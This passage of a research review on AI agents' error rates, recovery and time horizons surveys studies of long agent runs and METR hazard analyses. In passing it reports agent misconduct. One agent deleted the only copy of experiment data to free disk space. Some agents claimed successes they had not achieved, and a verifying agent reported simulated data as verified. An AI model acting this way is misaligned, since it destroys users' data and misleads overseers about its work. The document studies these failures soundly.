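Before accepting a move, the system asks for it several times and treats each answer as a vote. It stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is independently right with chance *p*, and that all wrong votes agree on the same answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong one does. The winning answer always has exactly *k* more votes than the other, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely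 as its mirror image. The chance of accepting the right answer is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes lets through about one wrong move in a million, which gives only a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three lets through about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead, *k*, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

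Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula relies on errors being independent. In the experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent. MAKER therefore discards long or badly formatted answers and asks again. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

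Voting also needs small steps. If each call had to produce several moves, two calls would agree only if they matched on all of them. If each move is right 99% of the time, the total cost under the paper's formula would be about 2.7 times higher with 100 moves per call than with one, and about 23,000 times higher with 1,000. The correct answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one, because otherwise voting makes the error more certain.

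Finally, the system has to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two good versions of a program may have almost no lines in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether answers are equivalent, though its judgements could also be wrong. They also gave the model the strategy and divided the task into steps, which an agent would have to do for itself on most real tasks. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a known plan for a very long time, but not that it can recover from a bad one.

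Whether this counts as recovery is also debatable. At an error rate of one in 1,000, three million votes would contain about 3,000 wrong ones, and MAKER would have outvoted them all. But MAKER votes before it makes each move, so in the three-state model voting lowers *q* and leaves *r* unchanged. If a wrong move did win a vote, later calls would continue from the resulting position, and nothing in the system would check for the mistake. LeCun's argument fails here because MAKER can discard a wrong output before it becomes a step.

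### Growing time horizons

Agents have quickly come to handle longer tasks, which is more general evidence for this view. If agents could not repair errors, they would need an error rate about ten times lower to succeed as often on a task with ten times as many steps. Yet Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

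The tasks also seem to require recovery. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only given what the agent has already tried. By contrast, it would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that could not recover from a failed fix would probably complete few tasks like the debugging one.

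Still, a longer horizon can come from fewer errors, better recovery or both. Cotra reports that the horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, a 2.4-fold increase. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human working time, and the starting values are *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05, either cutting *q* to about 0.012 or raising *r* to about 0.7 would produce that increase. Kwa and colleagues credit both greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, without settling how much each contributed.

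Some of the growth may come from agents needing fewer steps, which gives them fewer chances to make an error even if *q* and *r* stay the same. METR notes that when agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a tenfold longer horizon does not always mean a tenfold lower rate of fatal errors.

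The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Agents are clearly improving at long tasks, but to find out how much of that improvement is due to recovery, researchers have to examine what happens during the runs or give different agents the same error.

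### Errors that agents cannot undo or do not notice

The main objection to this view is that *r* is zero for some errors, and these may be the ones that matter most. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of the data from a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. No later step could have recovered the data, but a time horizon based on such scores would count the run as a success.

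Trying to recover can itself cause this kind of damage, for example when an agent repeats a payment that has already gone through. In *UndoBench* (Sah and colleagues, 2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. For irreversible actions, a check helps most if it comes before the action, as MAKER's voting does.

Unnoticed errors can have the same effect even when they would be easy to repair. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, lock-in typically happened a few steps before the first visible sign of trouble.

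A small share of such errors can cause most of the harm. If the agent in the model with *r* = 0.5 never notices one error in ten, *r* is zero for those errors, and survival over 100 steps drops from 77% to 63%. The unnoticed tenth then accounts for more than half of the fatal errors. Raising *r* to 0.95 for all the others would bring survival back to only about 70%. An agent's average recovery rate can therefore be high even when most of its failures come from errors it never tries to fix.

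In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The record held no such evidence in the remaining 28% of failed runs, so an agent would have needed to run a check that it never ran. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the failed runs, but no response removed the damage. These figures suggest that agents could catch many more errors by making better use of what they have already seen. They cannot show that *r* is zero, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its error and went on to succeed.

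## How often an early mistake ends a run, and whether it is the cause

Two large studies from 2026 cover successful runs as well as failed ones, so they can show how often agents recover. In both, people read the runs and marked the step where each one went wrong.

Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, one for every combination of 240 Terminal-Bench tasks, seven models and three harnesses, and 3,843 of these ran to completion. They kept only the 89 tasks with a full or nearly full set of runs, which left 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps. The agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run and made the final decisions.

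Of the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench (which they call computer use), 565 were on software bugs, and 102 were on the analysis of biological data. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. They could conclude that a failed run had no such step, whereas Zhao and colleagues' annotators marked a decisive error in every failed run.

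### When runs go wrong

In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, while the runs lasted a median of 27 steps. Lock-in came at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. Rahman and colleagues found that the first mistake also came at a median of about step 7 on Terminal-Bench, and at about step 14 in software engineering. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that errors also entered early in the failed runs of agent teams, typically 18% of the way through.

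Zhao and colleagues also measured the recovery window, the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. The median window was one step, but the windows varied a lot. About 39% of decisive errors left no step for recovery, and 20% left more than ten. This variation is why the median window can be one step when the median decisive error and the median lock-in are five steps apart.

The one-step window shows that agents in failed runs usually started building on the error almost at once. It doesn't show that agents usually have only one step to fix an error, because it covers only errors that agents never fixed. In successful runs, agents took a median of five steps to get back on course after an error, which would have been impossible if most errors became permanent after one.

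Only 18% of these runs ended soon after lock-in, the point at which the run was lost. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In others, the agent repeated the same approach, ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, or claimed a success it had not achieved. Failed repair attempts lasted a median of 12 steps, more than twice as long as successful ones.

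### How often agents recover

Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, or about 433 of 610. If all 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, agents recovered in about 27% of the runs with errors (433 of 1,617). Rahman and colleagues report that agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

These figures are close partly by coincidence. Rahman and colleagues' average combines a 72% recovery rate in software engineering with a 19% rate on Terminal-Bench, while all of Zhao and colleagues' runs were on Terminal-Bench. The two groups also counted mistakes differently. On Terminal-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found a mistake in 71% of successful runs. Rahman and colleagues found one in only 23%, probably because their definition excludes slips that do not lead away from a solution. Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed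 runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

Applying each group's percentages to Zhao and colleagues' 1,794 runs shows how much the definitions matter:

| Share of successful runs with a mistake | Recovery rate if every failed run had one | Recovery rate if 57% of failed runs had one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 71%, as in Zhao and colleagues | 27% | 39% |
| 23%, as in Rahman and colleagues | 11% | 17% |

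The recovery rate also depends on how good the agent is at the tasks. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study passed about a third of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, passes 82% on a later version of the benchmark. If 71% of its successes and all of its failures contained an error, its recovery rate would be 76%. The 27% figure comes from 2025 models that failed most of their tasks, so it probably understates how often current agents recover.

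The two studies are also not independent. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from the public collection behind *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which covers five of their seven models. Rahman and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs came from the same collection and the same five models, in two of the same three harnesses. Up to 890 runs, about half of each study's Terminal-Bench runs, could be in both. Their agreement on step 7 therefore adds little confidence beyond what either study gives alone.

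A recovery rate is more informative when compared with the success rate of runs without a mistake. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that agents in software engineering succeeded in about 77% of the runs in which annotators found no mistake and 72% of the runs with one, so the mistake made little difference. On Terminal-Bench the figures were about 52% and 19%, a much larger gap.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to better feedback in software engineering. Agents there recovered equally often whether or not they noticed the mistake, and on Terminal-Bench the rates were 18% and 16%. Some of the mistakes marked in software engineering may also have been harmless. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and differences between domains directional, because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

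### What the mistakes were

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but misused it, most often by acting on an unchecked assumption (31% of all failures) or neglecting a stated requirement (15%). In another 33%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or could not carry out a reasonable plan. The environment category, which consists almost entirely of outside obstacles, accounted for 9.4%.

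Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 95 failed runs. In 42% of them, the failure began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it began with a claim the agent had never checked. One failure began with a fault in the environment, and four began with flaws in the brief that the agents could not have known about.

These numbers suggest that misfortune rarely decides a run, but they undercount such cases. Zhao and colleagues could not use 1,197 runs, 24% of those they planned, because the runs ended abnormally or never finished, mainly due to infrastructure or harness problems. Among the runs they annotated, the environment category accounts for about 6%. They also kept only tasks with a nearly full set of runs, which probably removed the tasks with the least reliable environments.

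Li and colleagues filtered their own collection in a similar way. Starting from 7,936 runs, they dropped 1,425 that timed out and later another 825 that had a broken environment or corrupted task files. These exclusions make sense in a study of how agents reason. But finding out how often agents are unlucky would require looking at the excluded runs and separating real bad luck from cases where, say, the agent started a program that never finished.

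Zhao and colleagues found a visible error signal in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs had a response before lock-in. Part of this gap comes from how they counted responses. Successful runs have no lock-in, so a response at any point counted. In failed runs, only responses before lock-in counted, and the first visible sign usually came after it.

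Wang, Wen and colleagues' closer reading still supports the idea that agents neglect evidence. In 32 of the 68 failed runs that contained evidence against the agent's mistake, that evidence was already present when the agent made the mistake. Agents acknowledged the evidence and carried on in 19 of the 68 runs, and never mentioned it in 41. In one of the 19, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. When agents changed course, they typically replaced the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

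### Mistakes as signs of a hard task

An early mistake can precede a failure without causing it. Rahman and colleagues found that, in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. They conclude that one error makes the next far more likely.

Differences in difficulty alone can produce such a gap. Suppose that 95% of tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 5% are very hard, with a 60% chance. All runs are equally long, and no error affects any other. The chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step is then

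(0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.6²) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 45.8%

and the chance that it is wrong after a correct step is

(0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2%

The ratio in the example is about 21, larger than the roughly 14 in Rahman and colleagues' software runs, while the overall error rate of about 4% is close to their 4.3%. The wrong step changes nothing in the run, but it is strong evidence that the task is hard. If the first step an observer sees is wrong, their estimate of the chance that the task is hard rises from 5% to 76%.

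This means the ratio can't show how much errors spread, especially if annotators also marked later steps that merely built on the first mistake. Errors do sometimes spread, as they clearly did when GPT-5 built the website in the wrong folder.

Comparing several attempts by the same model at the same task removes most of the effect of task difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with about 7,000 runs in which 22 models tried 108 tool-use tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families, and counted a call to any other tool as off the usual path. After one such call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be off the path, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

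Lee's estimate compares calls within the same run, so the overall difficulty of the task can't explain the increase. The rate a little more than doubles, which is far less than the 14-fold rise in the other study, though the two studies measured different things. Even this smaller effect may not be due to errors, because an agent that picks an unusual search tool will often call it several times in a row, whether or not it was a bad choice.

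Lee also compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task to see when they diverge. The runs used similar tools through the first half, and a clear difference appeared only near the end. Lee takes this as evidence against a single early turning point. But the measure covers only the names of the tools, so it would miss an agent writing the right files in the wrong folder. The difference at the halfway point was also almost as large as at three quarters (0.012 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1), although only the later difference was statistically significant. Lee's data therefore fit gradual drift, but they don't rule out early errors that don't affect which tools the agent uses.

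Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested how well the start of a run predicts whether it will fail in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor based only on how often each model failed each task, with no information from the run itself, scored 0.945 on about 80,000 software runs. It gives the same rating to every attempt by one model at one task, so it can only score 0.5 among those attempts.

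Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors that used the first five turns of a run. These scored 0.69 across all the runs, but only 0.54 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task. After 20 turns, this second score rose to 0.65. In another set of 67,074 runs, all by a single stronger model, it was no better than guessing at any point. If obvious early blunders decided most runs, the first few turns should separate good attempts from bad ones much better than this. However, the predictors relied on features such as message length, error words and repetition, which a plausible false belief may not affect. Probes of a model's internal activations did little better early on.

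Repeated attempts also show how many failures could be due to luck. In Lee's data, the model failed all three attempts in 65% of model-task pairs, which account for about 85% of all failures. The other 15% happened on tasks that the same model solved at least once, so these are the failures that chance events during the run, including early mishaps, could most plausibly explain.

Early mistakes could still be the cause of the 85%. An agent may make the same mistake every time, for example by misreading the same ambiguous instruction. The mistake would then cause every failure, even though chance would not be involved.

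### The hindsight in "decisive"

Annotators choose a decisive error after they have read the whole run and know how it ended. Suppose an agent makes the same false assumption in 100 runs, corrects it in 70 and fails in 30. The annotators will record 30 decisive errors and 70 ordinary ones. Failure follows every decisive error by definition, so the decisive errors alone can't show that the chance of failure after this assumption is 30%.

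Li and colleagues' annotators traced each failed test back through the errors that led to it until they reached a step with no earlier error behind it. This is a sensible way to find where a problem began, but it also tends to place the origin near the start of the run, even if the agent had many later chances to fix the problem. Such errors are hard to recognise without knowing how the run ended. When Zhao and colleagues showed a language model only the beginning of each run, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

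The step identified as the cause also depends on the rule used to choose it. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, and compared it with the decisive step that other researchers had labelled in 88 of the same runs. The two matched in 40 runs. The earliest fault came before the labelled step in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. It came later in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and failed for another reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues also recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 failed runs, so correcting only the first might not have saved those runs.

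*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a causal definition. It defines a decisive deviation as the earliest difference between actions that turns a success into a failure. This definition compares the failed run with a successful course of action, whereas an annotator's label depends on a judgement about the failed run alone.

Cuadron and colleagues also separate actions that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, from those that don't, such as looking one up. Each additional deviation in an environment-changing action reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on simulated airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds lowers the chance of success to 11%. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect.

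The finding helps explain why so many successful runs contain errors, since a wrong lookup usually only wastes time. It is not very surprising, though, because these benchmarks score a run largely on the final state of a database, so a wrong change that the agent never reverses will almost always fail the check. The result is also a correlation across recorded runs, and tasks that require more complicated changes could produce both more deviations and more failures.

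### Changing one step and running again

An experimenter can test whether a step caused a failure by restoring the run to the moment before that step, changing the step and letting the same agent continue. This keeps the task, the agent and everything before that step the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of evidence, because a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure. They had two language models check 41 papers on agent failures, and the models found only one to three that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent.

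*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose several replacements for a step, and holds the step responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. But agents behave partly at random, so a rerun may succeed whatever the replacement. In one dataset, rerunning failed runs without guidance repaired 6.9% of them. At that rate, at least one of five reruns would succeed about 30% of the time even if the original step had done no harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the same agent choose the step again and measuring how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts, but Shah has validated it only on synthetic cases.

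In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock reports for a simulated online shop. When an agent failed, another model read the run and proposed one replacement action at a step of its choice. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They added a placebo by doing the same with the agent's original action, and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's.

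One study used 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps each. In all of them, the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task, and it rarely succeeded when restarted partway through with its own action, so the failures were not just bad luck. Even so, changing a single action with the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. At least one model succeeded on 57 of the 62 runs.

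The agents could do most of the work in these tasks but kept overlooking some fact, such as a memo that changed the delivery dates. This is good evidence that a consistent failure can depend on one step. A model that treated every consistent failure as a sign that the task was too hard would misclassify many of them.

The replacement step may not be the original mistake. An action at step 40 might undo or bypass an error from step 5, which would mean the early error had not yet settled the outcome. The sample also over-represents failures that one action can fix, because Canale and Soulis left out runs that ended when the agent ran out of steps. The agents were small models in an environment with no randomness, where restoring an earlier state exactly is easy.

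Restoring a state can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

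Replay can also test the combined effect of everything an agent leaves behind. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, agents fix a series of bugs in one code repository. They solved 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. The benchmark's creators attribute 48% of the later failures to this inherited state, so about half need another explanation.

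## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a run goes on

An agent's hazard is its chance of failing at the next step. If errors multiply, the hazard rises as a run goes on. If the agent repairs errors soon after making them, little damage builds up and the hazard can stay flat. It could also fall, for example if most fatal mistakes come from misreading the task, which mainly happens at the start.

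In the model of clean, contaminated and failed runs, with *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers can't fail at the first step because it starts clean. Its hazard then rises to 1.1% after 10 steps and 2.5% after 50. If the agent has a 50% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, the hazard levels off at about 0.26% within roughly five steps. A hazard that keeps rising for dozens of steps would therefore suggest that damage is accumulating. Several researchers have looked for a rising or falling hazard in the results behind METR's time horizons.

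### Ord's half-life

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its basic tool is the survival curve, *S*(*t*), the share still working at time *t*. Suppose 100 machines start together, and 50 are still running after one hour and 25 after two. Half of the machines running at the start of each hour failed during it, so the hazard, the rate at which surviving machines fail, is constant. If 35 were still running after two hours instead, only 30% of the survivors would have failed in the second hour, and the hazard would have fallen.

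Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this to METR's tasks. Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *S*(*t*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. Its 50% time horizon, *h*, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

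An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This also explains why an agent can have an eight-hour horizon but not a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. The agent has a 50% chance of completing each half, and so a 25% chance of completing both.

The model has only one number to fit. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon, and that the length for 99% is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies about 19 minutes at 80%. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

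Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak, because the hazard is also nearly constant in the three-state model when recovery is fast. A constant hazard suggests that damage isn't accumulating, which could be because the agent repairs its errors or because they end the run immediately.

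### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The scale *s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes over time. When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's curve. The hazard rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, as it does for newborns, who are at most risk in their first days.

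Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model tested. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the people METR had timed on the same tasks came out at about 0.37. These are the success rates that different shapes imply for an agent or person with a one-hour horizon:

| Task length | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
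| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower shape parameter is better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Hamilton took the results to suggest that agents do not accumulate errors and get worse, and that people are better than agents at correcting errors as they go. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

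In response to these results, Ord (2026) changed position, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because every model's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit at least as well as one with a single number.

The Weibull curve isn't clearly the right one, though. METR's curve is log-logistic, which means that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven models better and the log-logistic seven others. Alexander Barry compared many curves in a research note for METR (2026) and also found that the two predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. But the two curves differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the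 Weibull estimate of the task length for 99% reliability is a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate.

That disagreement matters for anyone who needs a very reliable agent, but it doesn't affect the direction of the hazard, because both fitted curves usually fall in a way that suggests a declining hazard. The more serious problem, which Hamilton mentions in passing, is that longer tasks in METR's data are also harder, and length and difficulty are hard to separate.

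### How a mixture of tasks looks like a falling hazard

METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following runs over time. Its success rate at one hour comes from tasks that take a person one hour, and its rate at two hours comes from other tasks that take two. If tasks differ in difficulty per minute of human work, the hazard can fall along the pooled curve even if it doesn't fall within any individual task.

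Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the rest, with a constant chance of failing per minute on each kind. At one hour it succeeds on 84% of the first kind and 6% of the second, so nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. The pooled chance of failing per minute therefore drops from about 2.5% at the start to 0.6% after an hour, even though it stays constant for each kind.

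Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It is long established in the study of human mortality, where the frailest people die first and the survivors seem to have become tougher.

METR's tasks vary widely in how hard they are for AI models, even among tasks that take people the same amount of time. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss estimated each task's difficulty and found that a sizeable share were as hard as a typical task that takes people 22 times as long. Some of that spread comes from errors in the human times. METR staff replied that nobody had timed a person on many of the longer tasks, so their lengths are only estimates.

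How much agents' performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues scored agents by the weighted share of subtasks they completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so a curve that pools the two would describe neither accurately.

The same objection applies to the gap between people and agents. Each model has its own curve, but the human curve combines many people of different ability. Ord noted in 2025 that this mix alone would make the human hazard seem to fall, even if each person's hazard were constant. The human shape parameter of 0.37 may therefore reflect a more varied group rather than better error correction.

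### Three hazards behind one curve

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly how much the pooled curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, every task has the same hazard shape *k* but its own difficulty, *Z*, which multiplies the hazard throughout. The chance of succeeding at a task of length *t* and difficulty *Z* is

exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

and the pooled curve is the average of this over all the difficulties. Take the log-logistic curve

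*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.8)

which gives success rates of about 75% at a quarter of the horizon, 50% at the horizon and 25% at four times the horizon. Its pooled hazard falls throughout. Zhao proves that a within-task shape of 0.8, 1 or 2 can produce this curve exactly, as can any other shape of at least 0.8. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. A higher shape makes success on each task drop more steeply with length, but a wider spread of difficulties flattens the average by just enough to compensate.

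In general, a log-logistic curve with an exponent β is compatible with any within-task shape of β or more. The same is true of a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's values of 0.6 to 0.9 are only lower limits on the within-task shape. More data would not distinguish between these shapes, because they produce identical pooled curves. In this model, the pooled curve itself implies a rising hazard only if β is above 1.

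Running the agent on each task twice does help. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the single-run chance squared:

exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*) *t*/*s*)^*k*)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success at a task of the same difficulty but 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This holds whatever *Z* is, so it also holds for the average. Succeeding at two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding at one two-hour task if the hazard is constant, and more likely if the hazard rises, because the risk of failure is then higher in the second hour of a task than in the first.

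In the example, the three shapes are indistinguishable from single runs but not from pairs. For tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, the results are:

| Within-task shape | Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Both of two runs succeed | Equally hard single run |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | Falling | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times as long |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 2 times as long |
| 2 | Rising | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times as long |

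We can learn about what happens inside runs from how often whole runs agree, because agreement depends on how much tasks vary in difficulty. If every task at the horizon were a coin toss, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never the others, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. More agreement therefore means that the tasks differ more. The more they differ, the more pooling them has flattened the overall curve, and the steeper the curves for individual tasks must be.

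When an agent repeats one of METR's tasks, it usually gets the same result. In their re-analysis of METR's time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if success depended only on the agent and the length of the task. The actual figure was 83%.

### What METR's repeated runs show

METR has published two sets of results from individual runs, and Zhao analysed both. The first, TH1.0, covers 170 tasks. For the second, TH1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. It also moved the agents to different evaluation software. The sets share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

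Zhao estimated 1/*k*, where values below 1 mean a rising hazard and values above 1 mean a falling one. No model in either set had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though they don't rule it out for every model.

For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1. In TH1.0 this was true of all five (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), whose estimated shapes ran from about 2.3 to 4.1. GPT-5's was 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.

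With a shape of 3.3, the risk of failure rises very steeply as a run goes on. If GPT-5 solved a task half the time, it would solve a version half as long 93% of the time and a version twice as long about once in 1,000 attempts.

The results from TH1.1 are less consistent. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all eligible models, the median of 1/*k* was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both groups have medians closer to 1 than the full set does, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining them. However, the three medians cover somewhat different models, and Zhao could not identify the cause.

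### Assumptions the data cannot check

Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, but they might not be. METR often launches runs in batches, and if a server is down for an hour, every run in a batch may fail. These shared failures make the task look harder than it is in the analysis, which makes the hazard seem to rise.

To reduce this risk, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, counting a new batch whenever start times were more than an hour apart. The five TH1.0 models still had intervals below 1. In TH1.1, only five of the ten strongest models had enough suitable runs, and three of those five had intervals below 1. Comparing different batches does not remove the effect of problems that last for days, such as a broken task that METR keeps running. The correlation between runs would have to be large to explain away the results (at least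 0.57 for the TH1.0 models), but Zhao's test was too weak to rule out a correlation that large for those models.

Zhao shows that the conclusion about direction also assumes a log-logistic pooled curve, though it doesn't require Weibull hazards. Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve isn't quite log-logistic, because difficulty for AI hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Dropping tasks under 8 minutes changed little in Zhao's analysis, since four of the five TH1.0 models and nine of the ten in TH1.1 still had intervals below 1. But when Zhao let the curve take any decreasing form, every interval included 1, so the data gave little evidence either way.

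Errors in the human times can be large, but they are less of a problem for Zhao's result. Barry estimates an 80% chance that one person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the true length, and an 80% chance that METR's estimated times are within a factor of four. Random error in measured times flattens the pooled curve and makes 1/*k* look larger than it is, so it tends to hide a rising hazard.

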